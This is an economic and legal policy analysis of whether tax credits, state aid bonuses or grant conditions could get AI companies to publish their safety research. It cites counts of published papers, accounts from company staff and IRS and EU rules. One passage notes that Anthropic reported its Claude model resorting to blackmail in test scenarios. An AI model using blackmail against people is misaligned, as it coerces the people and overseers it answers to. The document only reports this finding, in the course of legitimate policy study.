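These studies support the claim that publication increases learning, but they give only a rough idea of how much. Lucking and colleagues' estimates imply that each dollar of business research brings other companies about 54 cents a year through learning. If publication raised that by 15%, in line with the patent results, it would add about 8 cents a year. This calculation is crude because citations don't measure economic value. It also probably understates the gain from some AI research, since nearly all the inventions and papers in these studies were going to become public eventually. A training method that a company would otherwise keep secret permanently is closer to the wartime secrets, though the wartime secrecy orders were eventually lifted.

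AI also moves much faster than most patented technology. Publishing patents after 18 months instead of 42 made a real difference, but an 18-month embargo on a defence against jailbreaks might outlast the models the defence was meant to protect. Hegde and colleagues found that earlier publication raised research spending most in fields with short technology cycles, and raised citations most in fields where applicants valued secrecy. AI fits both descriptions, which suggests that prompt publication would teach outsiders more in AI than in the average industry.

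The same speed means the company loses more by publishing. Rivals may be able to copy a training method within weeks, long before a patent office could grant protection. The studies cannot show which effect is larger. Publication looks most worthwhile for findings with little commercial value, such as a test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon (leaving aside whether the test itself is safe to release). It looks least worthwhile for a method that makes a model both safer and better at its job.

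Like the estimates of social returns, nearly all these studies leave out harm prevented, and citations are a poor guide to it. A few developers could prevent a great deal of harm by adopting a published defence without citing it, while a much-cited paper on a risk might lead no developer to change anything. Williams's count of diagnostic tests comes closest to what we want, because it measures whether the knowledge reached people who could benefit. The equivalent for AI safety would be to count the deployed models that use a published method and measure how much less harm they cause.

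The studies also don't measure what others would gain from reading about a safety technique that failed, because patents and published papers mostly describe things that worked. The fall in near-duplicate patents suggests that companies use information about rivals to avoid wasted effort. Reports of failed experiments might help them avoid even more, but that is a guess.

### Who can use the results

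Readers gain from a paper only if they can use it. Economists call the ability to recognise, understand and apply useful outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". It depends on the reader's expertise and equipment, and often on having already done similar research. A chemist with an ordinary laboratory can follow the recipe in a chemical patent, which may be why the patent libraries helped chemistry most and why young and small companies benefited.

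Much AI safety research is hard to use without the means to train large models. Suppose a company finds that a change in training makes its largest model less likely to deceive users. A university group can read the paper but may be unable to train a model large enough to check the result. The group also may not learn whether the effect exists in smaller models. But another leading developer could try the change on its next training run.

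| Finding | Who could use a paper alone | What would help others use it |
|---|---|---|
| A test for harmful behaviour | Anyone with access to a model, if the paper includes the questions | Scoring code and the full set of questions |
| An account of how a leading model represents some concept | Mostly developers with similar models | Access to the model's internal workings, or a smaller open model that shows the same effect |
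| A training method that reduces deception | Developers that train large models | Code, training data and results at several model sizes |
| A failed experiment | Anyone planning something similar | Enough detail to tell whether the idea failed or the experiment was badly run |

A paper that only the leading developers can use may still provide most of the protection, so a small readership is not always a serious problem. But outsiders need code, data or some form of model access to check the claims or find a better method, and they often wouldn't get these if the rule required only a paper.

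Preparing code and data for outsiders takes staff time, however, and these materials usually reveal more commercial information than the paper does. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is riskier still, because the company cannot take them back if someone finds a dangerous use for them. When a finding depends on a leading model, outside researchers may therefore learn more from supervised access to the model than from a longer paper, with less risk than a full release.

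## How much safety research do AI companies already publish?

A publication condition changes nothing for results that a company would have published anyway. Under a publication bonus, the government pays extra for those results too, because it cannot tell which papers the bonus caused. If the bonus persuades a company to publish everything, the cost works out as:

cost per dollar of newly published research = bonus rate ÷ (1 − share published anyway)

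Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that publishing adds 20 cents' worth of learning to each dollar of research, and that the government pays a matching 20% bonus. A company that used to publish nothing receives 20 cents for each dollar of newly published research. One that already published half receives 40 cents, and one that already published 80% receives a full dollar. The amount above 20 cents is a transfer to the company, not a loss to society, but taxpayers still have to fund it.

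Outsiders don't know what share of its safety research any leading AI company publishes. Several studies have counted the safety papers companies publish, but there is no public record of the safety research they finish but don't publish.

### Counting the papers

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, or two to three a month across the three companies. The researchers read the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for safety terms in titles. They counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. They included only technical work on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, and sorted the papers by hand, with a language model as a check.

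Nearly two thirds of the papers were about training models on human judgments more effectively (31) or interpretability (19). Another 10 were about robustness, and nine were about safety evaluations. The search found no papers on controlling a model that might be working against its developer, although companies may have published some since.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader definition that also covered bias, privacy, policy and the effects of products already on the market. It compared five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft) with six US universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The study filtered 9,439 papers on generative AI by keyword, then used an OpenAI model to judge which concerned safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, including 383 from the companies. Dividing credit for each paper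 among its authors' institutions reduced the companies' total to 255. By that count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

The totals of 80 and 383 are compatible, because the studies cover different companies, years and topics. Comparing one company with another is harder, because the gaps between them change completely with the counting method. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (2026) counts everything on the research pages of three companies, while *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts safety papers with at least one author from each company.

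| What is counted | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research on the company's website (*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety*) | 86 posts since 2021 | 59 posts since 2016 | 233 papers since 2023 |
| All generative AI papers, by share of authorship (Strauss and colleagues) | 62 | 64 | 969 |
| Safety papers with any author from the company (*How much of ML research is about AI safety*) | 51 | 74 | 107 |

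Google DeepMind leads Anthropic by about two to one in the last row and sixteen to one in the row above it. The sixteen-to-one figure covers all research on generative AI, not only safety, and Strauss and colleagues count the rest of Google as part of DeepMind. The website totals in the first row are hard to compare because DeepMind keeps an index of its papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic choose which work to post. Co-authorship also affects the counts, since company researchers often mentor or join projects that others lead. If each safety paper is counted only under its main institution, DeepMind's total falls from 107 to 42.

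Even a careful search can miss important work. Strauss and colleagues' data omit the final version of one of OpenAI's best-known alignment papers, which covers training models to follow instructions and has about 13,000 citations. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version because a coding error left out relevant papers.

Trends are also hard to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* used a language model to sort the website titles into safety, capabilities and other topics. The share of safety work fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. But Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before, and publishing as much of it, while its product teams post more often, which would lower the share.

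Companies also produce only a small share of published safety research. *Brainrot* (2026) counts over 2,000 safety papers at the leading AI conferences in 2025, up from about 600 in 2022. Most of the growth seems to come from outside both AI companies and dedicated safety organisations. A tax credit would do little for universities, which generally owe no corporate tax and already publish their research.

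The companies' papers are unusually influential, however. In Strauss and colleagues' data, OpenAI's generative AI papers average 278 citations each and Anthropic's 131, compared with 22 for the universities. A few more papers from these companies could therefore matter more than the same number of university papers, if they contain enough detail to use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable models increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. The paper counts above don't distinguish safety papers that include such details from those that omit them.

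### Topics that companies rarely write about

Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers deal with the high-stakes uses and risks that Strauss and colleagues searched for, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, invented facts and copyright. After adjusting for shared authorship, the companies published nine papers on medical uses and eight on misinformation, while the universities published 53 on each. Six company papers covered persuasion, flattery and related behaviour. Neither group had a paper on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although families had already sued Character.AI over both.

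The search looked for particular words in titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some relevant papers. The universities' figure was just 6%, which suggests that commercial motives explain only part of the gap, but Strauss and colleagues make a plausible case that these motives matter. The companies hold the records of how people use their products, and those records could become evidence in a lawsuit. Outside researchers studying the same harms mostly have to work from press reports and a few public collections of chats.

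A publication condition wouldn't fix this, because it applies only to research a company has chosen to do. It could make the problem worse, because a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to study whether, for example, its chatbot makes lonely users lonelier.

### What is known about unpublished work

The online essay *On closed-door AI safety research* is the fullest collection of evidence on withheld research. It draws on public statements and questions put to current and former employees. Accounts from OpenAI conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher there, said the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, but later added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he met resistance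 when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such risks.

These accounts may all be accurate. French-Owen described a large group that worked mainly on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). Much of that is routine engineering, which researchers seldom write up. Gao meant a smaller body of research on more distant risks. A former policy researcher at OpenAI also told the essay's author that approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution.

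The evidence on Google DeepMind comes mainly from an April 2025 *Financial Times* report, which the essay summarises. The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff said that DeepMind had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival models. The embargo was not specific to safety research. A tax rule that allowed companies to wait six months before publishing would not shorten this delay.

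In Strauss and colleagues' data, DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they suggest that competition may be one cause. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which don't sell chatbots, so part of the fall may come from the database rather than a real drop in publishing.

Anthropic's staff gave the most favourable account. In late 2023, a senior employee told the essay's author that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. A second researcher later said that staff were generally free to publish but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of producing it.

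The essay compares AI laboratories with self-driving car companies, which are reluctant to share crash data. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry for a 2025 study and found that companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. One interviewee called data "the new gold". Others worried that the way a company collected and labelled its data would reveal how its models worked. As a result, companies duplicated a lot of work, and several drove around the San Francisco Bay Area recording much the same thing.

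The comparison shows that companies can have commercial reasons to keep safety knowledge to themselves, but it is weaker evidence of how often AI companies do so. A self-driving car company must show that its cars are reasonably safe before putting them on the road, so safety knowledge determines who reaches the market first. AI companies have faced no such requirement for most of their history. Crash data is also far more expensive to gather than many AI safety ideas are to test.

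This evidence shows only that the three companies withhold some safety research. It comes from fewer than a dozen people, several of them anonymous, talking about different teams in different years. None of them estimates how much is withheld, and their accounts may be biased by grievances among former employees or loyalty among current ones. The essay's author is confident that unpublished work exists but much less sure why, and thinks innocent explanations probably account for most of it.

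### Which reasons for withholding could money change?

A tax credit is most likely to increase publication when the obstacle is the work of writing up results. Researchers under pressure to ship the next model may never turn an internal memo into a paper, particularly if the result is a modest improvement on a known method. Suppose a study costs $400,000 and writing it up for publication would cost another $50,000. A 25% credit on the study alone is worth $100,000, twice the cost of the writing. The credit helps less if the company is short of researchers rather than cash, because it doesn't free up their time. Accepting brief research notes would help more in that case, and would cost the government nothing.

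Competition is harder to overcome, because the credit has to outweigh the profit a company expects to lose by publishing. That loss depends heavily on the type of research. A company that learns how to stop its model cheating on tasks may want to keep the method secret, because customers will pay for a model that doesn't cheat. Customers seldom pay for protection against catastrophes, so a company should lose little by publishing research that helps only with those, and a small credit might be enough.

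The publication counts complicate this argument. The largest category in Delaney and colleagues' survey, training on human judgments, is also one of the most commercially useful, because it makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer. Companies still published 31 papers on it. They may have done far more such work than they released, or they may have decided that a head start in applying the ideas was enough protection. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

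A company may also fear for its reputation. If it publishes a paper on an unsolved danger, people may ask why it is still selling the product. If the paper describes an effective but expensive safeguard, they may ask why the company isn't using it. After Anthropic reported that its Claude model had resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, one commenter on the essay complained that the press had vilified the only company willing to publish such research. A credit of a few million dollars is unlikely to reassure a legal department worried about lawsuits. A publication condition might help if most companies accepted it, because a company that reported a damaging result would no longer stand out. But companies can decline a tax credit, and those with the most damaging results have the most reason to do so.

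A tax credit should not persuade companies to publish research that is dangerous to release. A company that has found a reliable way around the safeguards on a model already in use has good reason to keep the details private, and a payment for publishing would tempt it to underestimate the risk. The danger varies by field. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability fairly safe to publish, but attackers could learn from some work on resisting attacks which defenses they need to overcome.

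Some researchers also worry about how published work affects future models. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include public safety tests. A later model could then pass a test because it has seen the questions. A more speculative concern, which the researcher Alex Turner calls "self-fulfilling misalignment", is that models may learn to misbehave by reading that AI systems misbehave. Turner doesn't think people should stop publishing for this reason, and doubts that self-censorship would make a noticeable difference among trillions of words. The problem with tests is more practical, and a company can reduce it by publishing its method and some sample questions while keeping the rest private. Funding could also pay for new questions to replace those that leak.

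*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests tax breaks to offset what companies lose by publishing, but only for research that demonstrably improves results on independent safety tests. This condition would reward useful findings and not just spending, but it would exclude most of the work that companies have the least commercial reason to publish, such as failed experiments and warnings about problems no one can yet solve.

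### Why companies publish without a subsidy

Publishing helps a company hire and keep researchers, who build their careers on papers. A company that forbids publishing may lose staff to one that allows it. Delaney and colleagues add that a reputation for safety attracts customers as well as talent, and limits the damage if a model is later involved in an accident.

Publishing can also help a company shape how others work. If other developers and regulators adopt the company's test for dangerous capabilities, it will already have the tools and staff to run it. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have even influenced how researchers define problems, for example by treating bias as a feature of a model's personality instead of a pattern of errors that affects particular groups of people. Publishing can also show that a company is willing to cooperate. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran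 their own safety tests on each other's public models, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes one aim as showing that leading laboratories could work together on safety.

Publishing a striking discovery helps a company with hiring and prestige, but a failed experiment or a replication of someone else's result does neither. Even without a subsidy, companies are therefore most likely to publish the work that would look best in a claim for the credit.

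The benefits don't motivate every company equally either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI developers, gives Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−. The other six get between D+ and D−. The grade covers matters such as incident reporting and policy positions, so it is only a rough guide to how much research a company publishes. Still, the grades suggest a problem for a publication condition. Companies that do a lot of safety research would receive most of the credit, and the leading ones seem to be relatively open already. The less open companies may have little to disclose. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, for instance.

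### What transparency laws already make public

Some disclosure is now compulsory. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger security. They must report serious incidents to a state agency. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice for the most capable models prepare similar documents, but send the detailed versions to regulators.

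These rules seem to have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, though some still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits.

Safety reports on models, which developers often call system cards, differ from research results. A report might state that a model refused 98% of requests for help with a weapon, which informs the public about that model. Another developer could learn much more from a paper on how the company trained the model to refuse, which methods it tried first and why they failed. SB 53 requires no such paper, and Strauss and colleagues left system cards out of their count of research. If a tax rule accepted system cards as publication, companies could claim the credit for documents that the law already requires.

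## Do any tax or state aid rules already reward publication?

Ordinary research tax credits do not reward publication, but two other sets of rules do. In the United States, publication is one factor in whether a tax-exempt institute owes tax on research it does for companies. In the EU, governments may pay a larger share of a company's research costs if the company shares the results widely. Both sets of rules predate the AI safety proposals and contain answers to some of the drafting questions those proposals leave open.

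### What research credits reveal

To qualify for the US research credit, a company must be experimenting to resolve a technical uncertainty about a product, process or piece of software. The company does not have to publish the result. Treasury rules also accept research whose results are new to the company but already known to other experts. Two AI developers could therefore solve the same problem in secret and both claim the credit.

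Tax confidentiality also hides the claim. Section 6103 of the US tax code forbids IRS staff to disclose tax returns, or information from them, unless the law makes an exception. The ban covers the credits a company claims and whether the IRS is auditing it. An official who deliberately breaks the rule can go to prison for up to five years. The IRS may publish totals that can't be used to identify a company, and listed companies often report the overall value of their research credits in their accounts, but neither figure shows which projects earned the credit.

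This would make it hard for outsiders to check whether a company had met a publication condition. Outsiders who suspected that Matrix had published only half of its credited research could not find out which research it had claimed for. Confidentiality would also limit the help that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the Treasury to get from other agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could advise on general definitions, but would normally need the company's consent or a legal exception to see its claim. Congress can write such exceptions. When it created a clean energy manufacturing credit in 2009, it required the Treasury to publish each successful applicant's name and credit amount.

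Australia does something similar for its general research incentive. About two years after the end of the financial year, the Australian Taxation Office publishes each claimant's name, business number and claimed research spending, but not the research's subject or findings. If Matrix were Australian, a journalist could see that it had claimed for $40 million of research and ask why its website contained no papers. But if Matrix had published papers, the journalist could not match them to the spending, and after the two-year delay the models involved might be out of use.

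### The publication test for tax-exempt research

The closest US precedent concerns nonprofit research organisations that are exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, the provision that covers charities. Many of them also do research for paying companies. *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), an official IRS statement of how tax law applies to particular facts, sets out when such work still counts as scientific research in the public interest.

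The organisation in this ruling regularly does research under contract for sponsors, who pay for the work and receive the results and any patents. The research can qualify even if the sponsor owns the results, so the outcome depends on whether the public can read about it. The IRS considers two situations.

In the first, the organisation publishes the results and all relevant information during the project or soon after it ends. If the sponsor wants a patent, the organisation delays publication until the sponsor has had a reasonable opportunity to apply. This research passes the test, and the organisation owes no tax on its income from the project.

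In the second, the sponsor wants secrecy for business reasons. Sometimes it asks the organisation never to publish, so that a process or technical data stays secret. Sometimes it wants a patent but delays applying, to control when the invention becomes public. In both situations the research fails the test and counts as an unrelated business, meaning a commercial activity that does not further the organisation's exempt purpose, and the organisation owes tax on the profit.

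To pass, publication must be "adequate and timely". It is adequate if it discloses substantially all the information about the results that interested readers would find useful. An organisation that patents its results must also make public something beyond what the patent reveals. This test is much more demanding than the outline from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which only uses the word "publish". A short post announcing that a training method had made a model more honest, without explaining how to use the method, would probably fail.

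The ruling requires the organisation to publish as soon after finishing the research as it reasonably can without endangering the sponsor's patent rights, but it sets no fixed deadline. US law at the time let an inventor apply for a patent up to 12 months after publishing, so prompt publication rarely had to endanger US patent rights. In many other countries, a sponsor that wants a patent usually has to apply before the results are published.

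The ruling allows a delay in publication only for securing ownership. Suppose a nonprofit institute tests a new model for Matrix and finds that it deceives users. If Matrix asked the institute to hold the paper until after the product launch, the project would fail the ruling's test. The ruling does not cover delays for security, such as a few months for a developer to fix a flaw before attackers can read about it, so an AI safety credit would need its own rule for them.

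The penalty for secrecy is also small, because the tax falls on the institute's profit and not on the whole contract. Suppose Matrix pays the institute $1 million for research that costs $900,000. The institute keeps its $100,000 profit if it publishes, but owes 21% of it, or $21,000, if it agrees to secrecy. Matrix could make up the difference by paying about $27,000 more, since the extra fee is taxable too, which would add less than 3% to the price. Under a 25% credit with a publication condition, keeping $1 million of research secret would cost Matrix $250,000, roughly nine times as much.

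Matrix's taxes would not depend on publication. A company that pays for contract research, bears the risk of failure and has rights to the results can generally count part of the cost towards the ordinary research credit. The institute could therefore owe tax on a secret project that earns its sponsor a tax credit.

Other exemptions narrow the test's reach further. Colleges, universities and hospitals do not owe this tax on research income, whoever pays for the research and even if they keep the results secret. Organisations that mainly do fundamental research and make the results freely available are also exempt on their research income. The publication test therefore matters most to independent institutes doing applied work for companies, including a fair number of the nonprofits that might test AI models.

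An institute that did too much secret work would risk losing its tax exemption, in addition to owing tax on each contract. It can do some research that does not serve an exempt purpose, but it loses the exemption if such research becomes its primary purpose. For an institute that relies on donations, that risk could be a much stronger reason to publish than a $21,000 tax bill.

### Serving the public without publishing

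Publication is only one way for research to qualify. Under the regulation that the ruling interprets, the IRS's *§ 1.501(c)(3)–1*, scientific research is in the public interest if it meets any of these conditions:

- The results, including any patents and processes, are available to the public on a non-discriminatory basis.
- The organisation does the research for the US federal government, a state or a local government.
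- The research aims to benefit the public. Published research is one example, and the others are research that helps educate university students, seeks a cure for a disease or attracts industry to an area.

The government route allows controlled sharing of results. An institute could study whether a model helps people make biological weapons, deliver its findings only to a federal agency, and still qualify, provided it does the work for the government. Sending the government a copy of a secret report that a company had commissioned would not clearly be enough.

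Research into a cure for a disease qualifies because of its aim, whether or not anyone publishes it. This resembles the argument that safety research protects people even when a company keeps it secret. The regulation's list doesn't include AI safety, but the list only gives examples, so an institute could argue that preventing a catastrophe should qualify as curing a disease does. The argument would be weaker for work that a company commissioned and kept secret for commercial reasons, which the IRS rejected in 1976.

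Two limits in the IRS regulation would matter to AI companies. An organisation does not qualify as scientific if it does research only for its creators, unless they are charities themselves, so Matrix could not set up a nonprofit to do its safety research and claim that this served the public. The regulation also excludes ordinary product testing from scientific research, which might rule out a developer's routine checks before each release. However, testing consumer products for public safety is a separate exempt purpose, and its definition does not mention publication.

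The IRS is flexible about where research results appear and who gains prestige from them. *Rev. Rul. 69-526* (1969) held that a research organisation set up by a group of heart specialists qualified for tax exemption. The organisation shared its findings through journals, lectures and film strips, and the doctors' improved reputations did not count against it. By the same reasoning, a published safety paper would be no less of a public benefit if it also improved an AI company's hiring and prestige.

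### The EU's publication bonus

State aid is government support that favours particular companies and could distort trade within the EU. A member state normally has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and wait for approval before granting it. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 651/2014* (2014), usually called the General Block Exemption Regulation, lets governments skip this step if the aid stays within set limits.

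The limits on aid for research projects depend on how close the work is to a finished product. Aid may cover up to 100% of the cost of fundamental research, 50% for industrial research and 25% for experimental development, according to the current rules as reproduced by the Research Council of Norway, which applies them because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area. Industrial research seeks new knowledge for new or much better products, and its definition mentions artificial intelligence. Experimental development applies existing knowledge to a product. Finding a new way to make models honest would probably be industrial research, while fitting a known method to a chatbot due for release next month would be experimental development.

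The government may add 15 percentage points for industrial research or experimental development if the results are "widely disseminated", which a company can achieve with conference talks, papers, open archives or open-source software. Smaller companies can also receive extra aid for their size, but the total may not exceed 80% of the project's cost. For a €10 million industrial research project, the maximum aid is therefore:

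| Company | Without the bonus | With the bonus | Most that publishing can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | €5 million | €6.5 million | €1.5 million |
| Medium-sized | €6 million | €7.5 million | €1.5 million |
| Small | €7 million | €8 million | €1 million |

A small company gains least because it reaches the 80% limit. This seems backwards, since the European accounting studies suggest that disclosure harms small companies most. The figures are also maximums, so a government can offer less or leave the bonus out of its scheme.

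The spillover argument supports a bonus structured this way, and the bonus's size is plausible too. A crude estimate is that publication adds about 8 cents' worth of learning a year to each dollar of research, so a bonus of 15 cents per dollar equals the value of roughly two years of extra learning. This assumes the company would otherwise have kept the results secret.

The bonus may often lead to no extra publication, because a company can earn the same 15 points in other ways. It can work with a university that bears at least 10% of the costs and is free to publish its own results. It can work with a smaller company, or with a company in another member state, as long as no partner bears more than 70% of the costs. Or it can carry out the project in one of the EU's poorer regions. A company that does any of these gets no further points for publishing. Many AI safety projects already involve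 universities, so the bonus might give their corporate partners little reason to publish.

The Commission added licensing as a further alternative after 2014. The company must promise to license any results protected by intellectual property rights promptly, at a market price and without favouring particular customers. This addresses the kind of restriction that held up work on Celera's genes. But it gives outsiders no right to read the research for free, and it helps little with an unpatented training method that the company keeps secret. The EU treats publication and licensing as substitutes, although a rival that wants to adopt a safety technique may need both.

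Publication matters more clearly in a larger bonus of 25 percentage points for cross-border projects. At least three countries must have designed the project together and chosen it through an open call, and companies from several countries must take part. The company must also either disseminate the results widely in at least three countries or offer licences at a market price to any interested party in the European Economic Area. A large company that meets these conditions could receive 75% of its industrial research costs. If it kept the results to itself, it could still receive 65% through collaboration alone, so publishing or licensing the results of a €10 million project would be worth up to €1 million.

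"Widely disseminated" is much vaguer than the American test. The clause sets no deadline and no minimum level of detail. A company might satisfy it with a conference talk that left out the code, the data and the failed experiments. This part of the regulation does not require companies to publish fundamental research, which can receive the most generous aid.

### Aid that depends on publication

A few state aid rules make publication a condition of aid rather than a reason for a bonus. The strictest covers research for the fishing and fish-farming industry. As adopted in 2014, the European Commission's block exemption allowed governments to pay the full cost of this research if the results were free online for at least five years. The results had to appear when the project ended, or earlier if members of any particular organisation received them before then.

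An announcement also had to appear online before the project started, giving the project's goals, the expected date of the results and where to find them. Similar announcements for AI safety research would make it obvious if a company ran ten projects and published only the two most flattering results. An announcement could reveal something useful to competitors, but much less than the results would.

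The fisheries rule had two advantages that an AI safety credit would lack. The money went directly to a research organisation, which did not sell fish and so had little reason to keep its results secret. The project also had to be of interest to every company in that part of the industry. A government that pays the full cost of such work can reasonably expect all of it to be published. But an AI company that receives a 25% credit pays the other 75% itself, and its competitors may gain from the published results.

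The European Commission's *Draft Commission Regulation declaring certain categories of aid* would replace the current block exemption. It would let governments pay up to half the cost of investment research on small companies, but only if the research becomes public. An analyst could give the research to paying clients first, but would then have to release it to everyone "in the same form" within three months, a far shorter delay than the 18 months in patent law. The analyst could not give clients the full report and the public only a summary.

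### The replacement due in January 2027

The current block exemption expires on December 31, 2026. According to its *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation* (2026), the European Commission plans to adopt a replacement at the end of 2026, which would take effect on January 1, 2027. The Commission consulted the public on a draft from February to April. In late October, *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026), a position paper from The Guild, a network of research universities, still treated the new rules as a draft. The Commission does not appear to have adopted them by early December.

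The European Commission draft keeps the 50% limit for industrial research, the 25% limit for experimental development and the 15-point increase. It also adds a combined category called applied research, with a limit of 30%, so that governments need not separate the two kinds of work. That would simplify claims for AI safety, where the same team may discover a method and build it into a product within weeks. It would also lower the base rate for a project that is mostly industrial research. Since the Commission can still revise the draft, a government planning a publication bonus for 2027 should wait for the final wording.

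### Would an AI safety credit be state aid?

EU state aid rules would not apply to a US credit, but they could apply if France or Ireland copied the idea. Forgone tax counts as government support, just as a grant does. A general research credit usually falls outside the rules because companies in every industry can claim it, so it does not favour any of them.

A credit limited to AI safety would probably favour some companies. In *World Duty Free* (2016), a case about Spanish tax relief for buying shares in foreign companies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a tax break can be selective even if any company could in theory qualify. The test is whether it departs from the normal tax rules and treats companies in comparable positions differently. A drug company and an AI developer both spend money on research, but only the AI developer is likely to benefit much from the credit.

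A government could argue that the two are not comparable because only the AI developer is reducing the dangers of AI. But the courts compare companies in light of the tax system's purpose, and corporate income tax exists to tax profits, not to make AI safe. The government could also argue that banks and hospitals do AI safety research too, but this would help only if the credit was open to them and its definition did not fit only a handful of developers. Whether the credit counts as aid would depend on the details, but a cautious government would plan for it to count.

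A 25% credit is well below the 50% limit for industrial research, so there is ample room for a publication bonus. The size of the claims could be a larger problem. Under the European Commission draft, aid above €35 million to one company for one industrial research project would fall outside the exemption, and the government would have to notify the Commission separately.

State aid must have an incentive effect, which usually means that the company applies before starting the project. As Nicolaides, a state aid scholar, explains in Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, the draft presumes that a tax break has this effect if companies qualify automatically under objective criteria. A publication condition could jeopardize that presumption if officials had to judge whether each paper was detailed enough, because the credit might no longer be automatic. A government could avoid this with a simple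 rule, such as requiring a full report in a named public archive by a fixed date, but companies could more easily satisfy such a rule with an uninformative paper.

State aid law would at least make the claims more visible than they are in the United States. According to Lexxion, the draft requires governments to publish information on every award above €100,000 and keep records for ten years. As in Australia, outsiders could see who received money, but not necessarily the research.

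### How often companies claim the bonus, and who checks

There seems to be no public count of the projects that have received extra aid for dissemination. The European Commission reports that governments gave aid under 6,509 block-exempted measures in 2024, 69% of all active state aid measures. This figure shows how widely governments use the regulation, but not how many companies published in order to earn the 15 points or how many would have published anyway. A single measure can also cover many projects, or none that involve research.

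There is just as little evidence on enforcement. The Research Council of Norway requires every company that receives research aid to sign a declaration about its size and whether it is in financial difficulty, but the declaration does not cover dissemination. The council's contracts make the company leading the project responsible for keeping within the aid limits. This is only weak evidence that the council scrutinises a company's finances more closely than its papers, because it may check publications in another way, such as when a project ends.

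Better evidence may not become available. Governments now have to evaluate aid schemes with annual budgets above €150 million after the money is paid out, but Lexxion notes that the draft would drop this requirement. A country that wanted to know whether a publication bonus had changed what companies release would have to collect the data itself, starting with how much they published before the bonus began.

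## What do the Bayh-Dole Act and public grant rules show?

A government that funds research through a grant or contract can include conditions about the results in the agreement. The best-known US example is the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities and companies own the inventions they make with federal money. They must disclose those inventions to the funding agency, which can keep the disclosures confidential, but the Act does not require anyone to publish.

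Other grant rules address publication, but some only require free access to papers that researchers have already chosen to publish. The clearest US duty to publish covers clinical trial results, and its record shows that people often fail to meet such a duty when nobody enforces it.

### Who the Bayh-Dole Act covers

Before 1980, the US government usually kept ownership of inventions from research it funded. Many went unused, partly because universities had little reason to find uses for inventions they did not own. The Bayh-Dole Act let small businesses, universities and other nonprofits keep ownership if they met certain conditions. Large companies gained broadly the same rights through a presidential memorandum in 1983 and an executive order in 1987, according to *Technology Transfer* (1999), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.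 A leading AI developer could therefore own what it invented with a federal research grant.

The Act applies only to inventions that someone could patent or protect in a similar way. Suppose Matrix, the imaginary AI developer, receives a federal grant to study defences against jailbreaks. It develops a new defence that works, finds that three others fail, and discovers that its current model is easier to jailbreak than it had thought. Under the Act, Matrix has to report only the new defence, because the other findings aren't inventions. Those findings might be more useful to other developers, and other terms of the grant might require a progress report that mentions them.

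### From invention to march-in rights

GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2026) sets out the usual deadlines. At most steps, the public learns nothing.

| Step | Usual timing | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient reports the invention to the agency | Within two months of hearing about it from the inventor | Nothing, while the agency withholds the report |
| The recipient decides whether to own the invention | Within two years of reporting it | Nothing |
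| The recipient applies for a patent | Within a year of choosing ownership | The contents of the application, usually 18 months after filing |
| The government gets a free licence | When the recipient keeps ownership | Nothing new |
| The recipient reports how it is using the invention | Every year | Nothing, because the law treats these reports as confidential |
| The agency forces the owner to license the invention | Only on certain grounds | Nothing new about how the invention works |

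If the recipient misses one of the first three deadlines, the agency can take ownership of the invention. The government's licence lasts as long as the patent and costs nothing, but it covers only government purposes. The Department of Defense could therefore use Matrix's jailbreak defence on its own systems without paying, while a rival AI company selling chatbots could not.

The reports on use include whether the recipient has licensed the invention or put it on the market. Some universities told GAO that these reports take more time than any other part of the process. One hired another full-time employee after a 2023 change to the reporting system required it to report on every invention it had chosen to own.

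The last step in the table is known as march-in. The agency tells the owner to license the invention to another company on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. It can do this only if at least one of four grounds applies:

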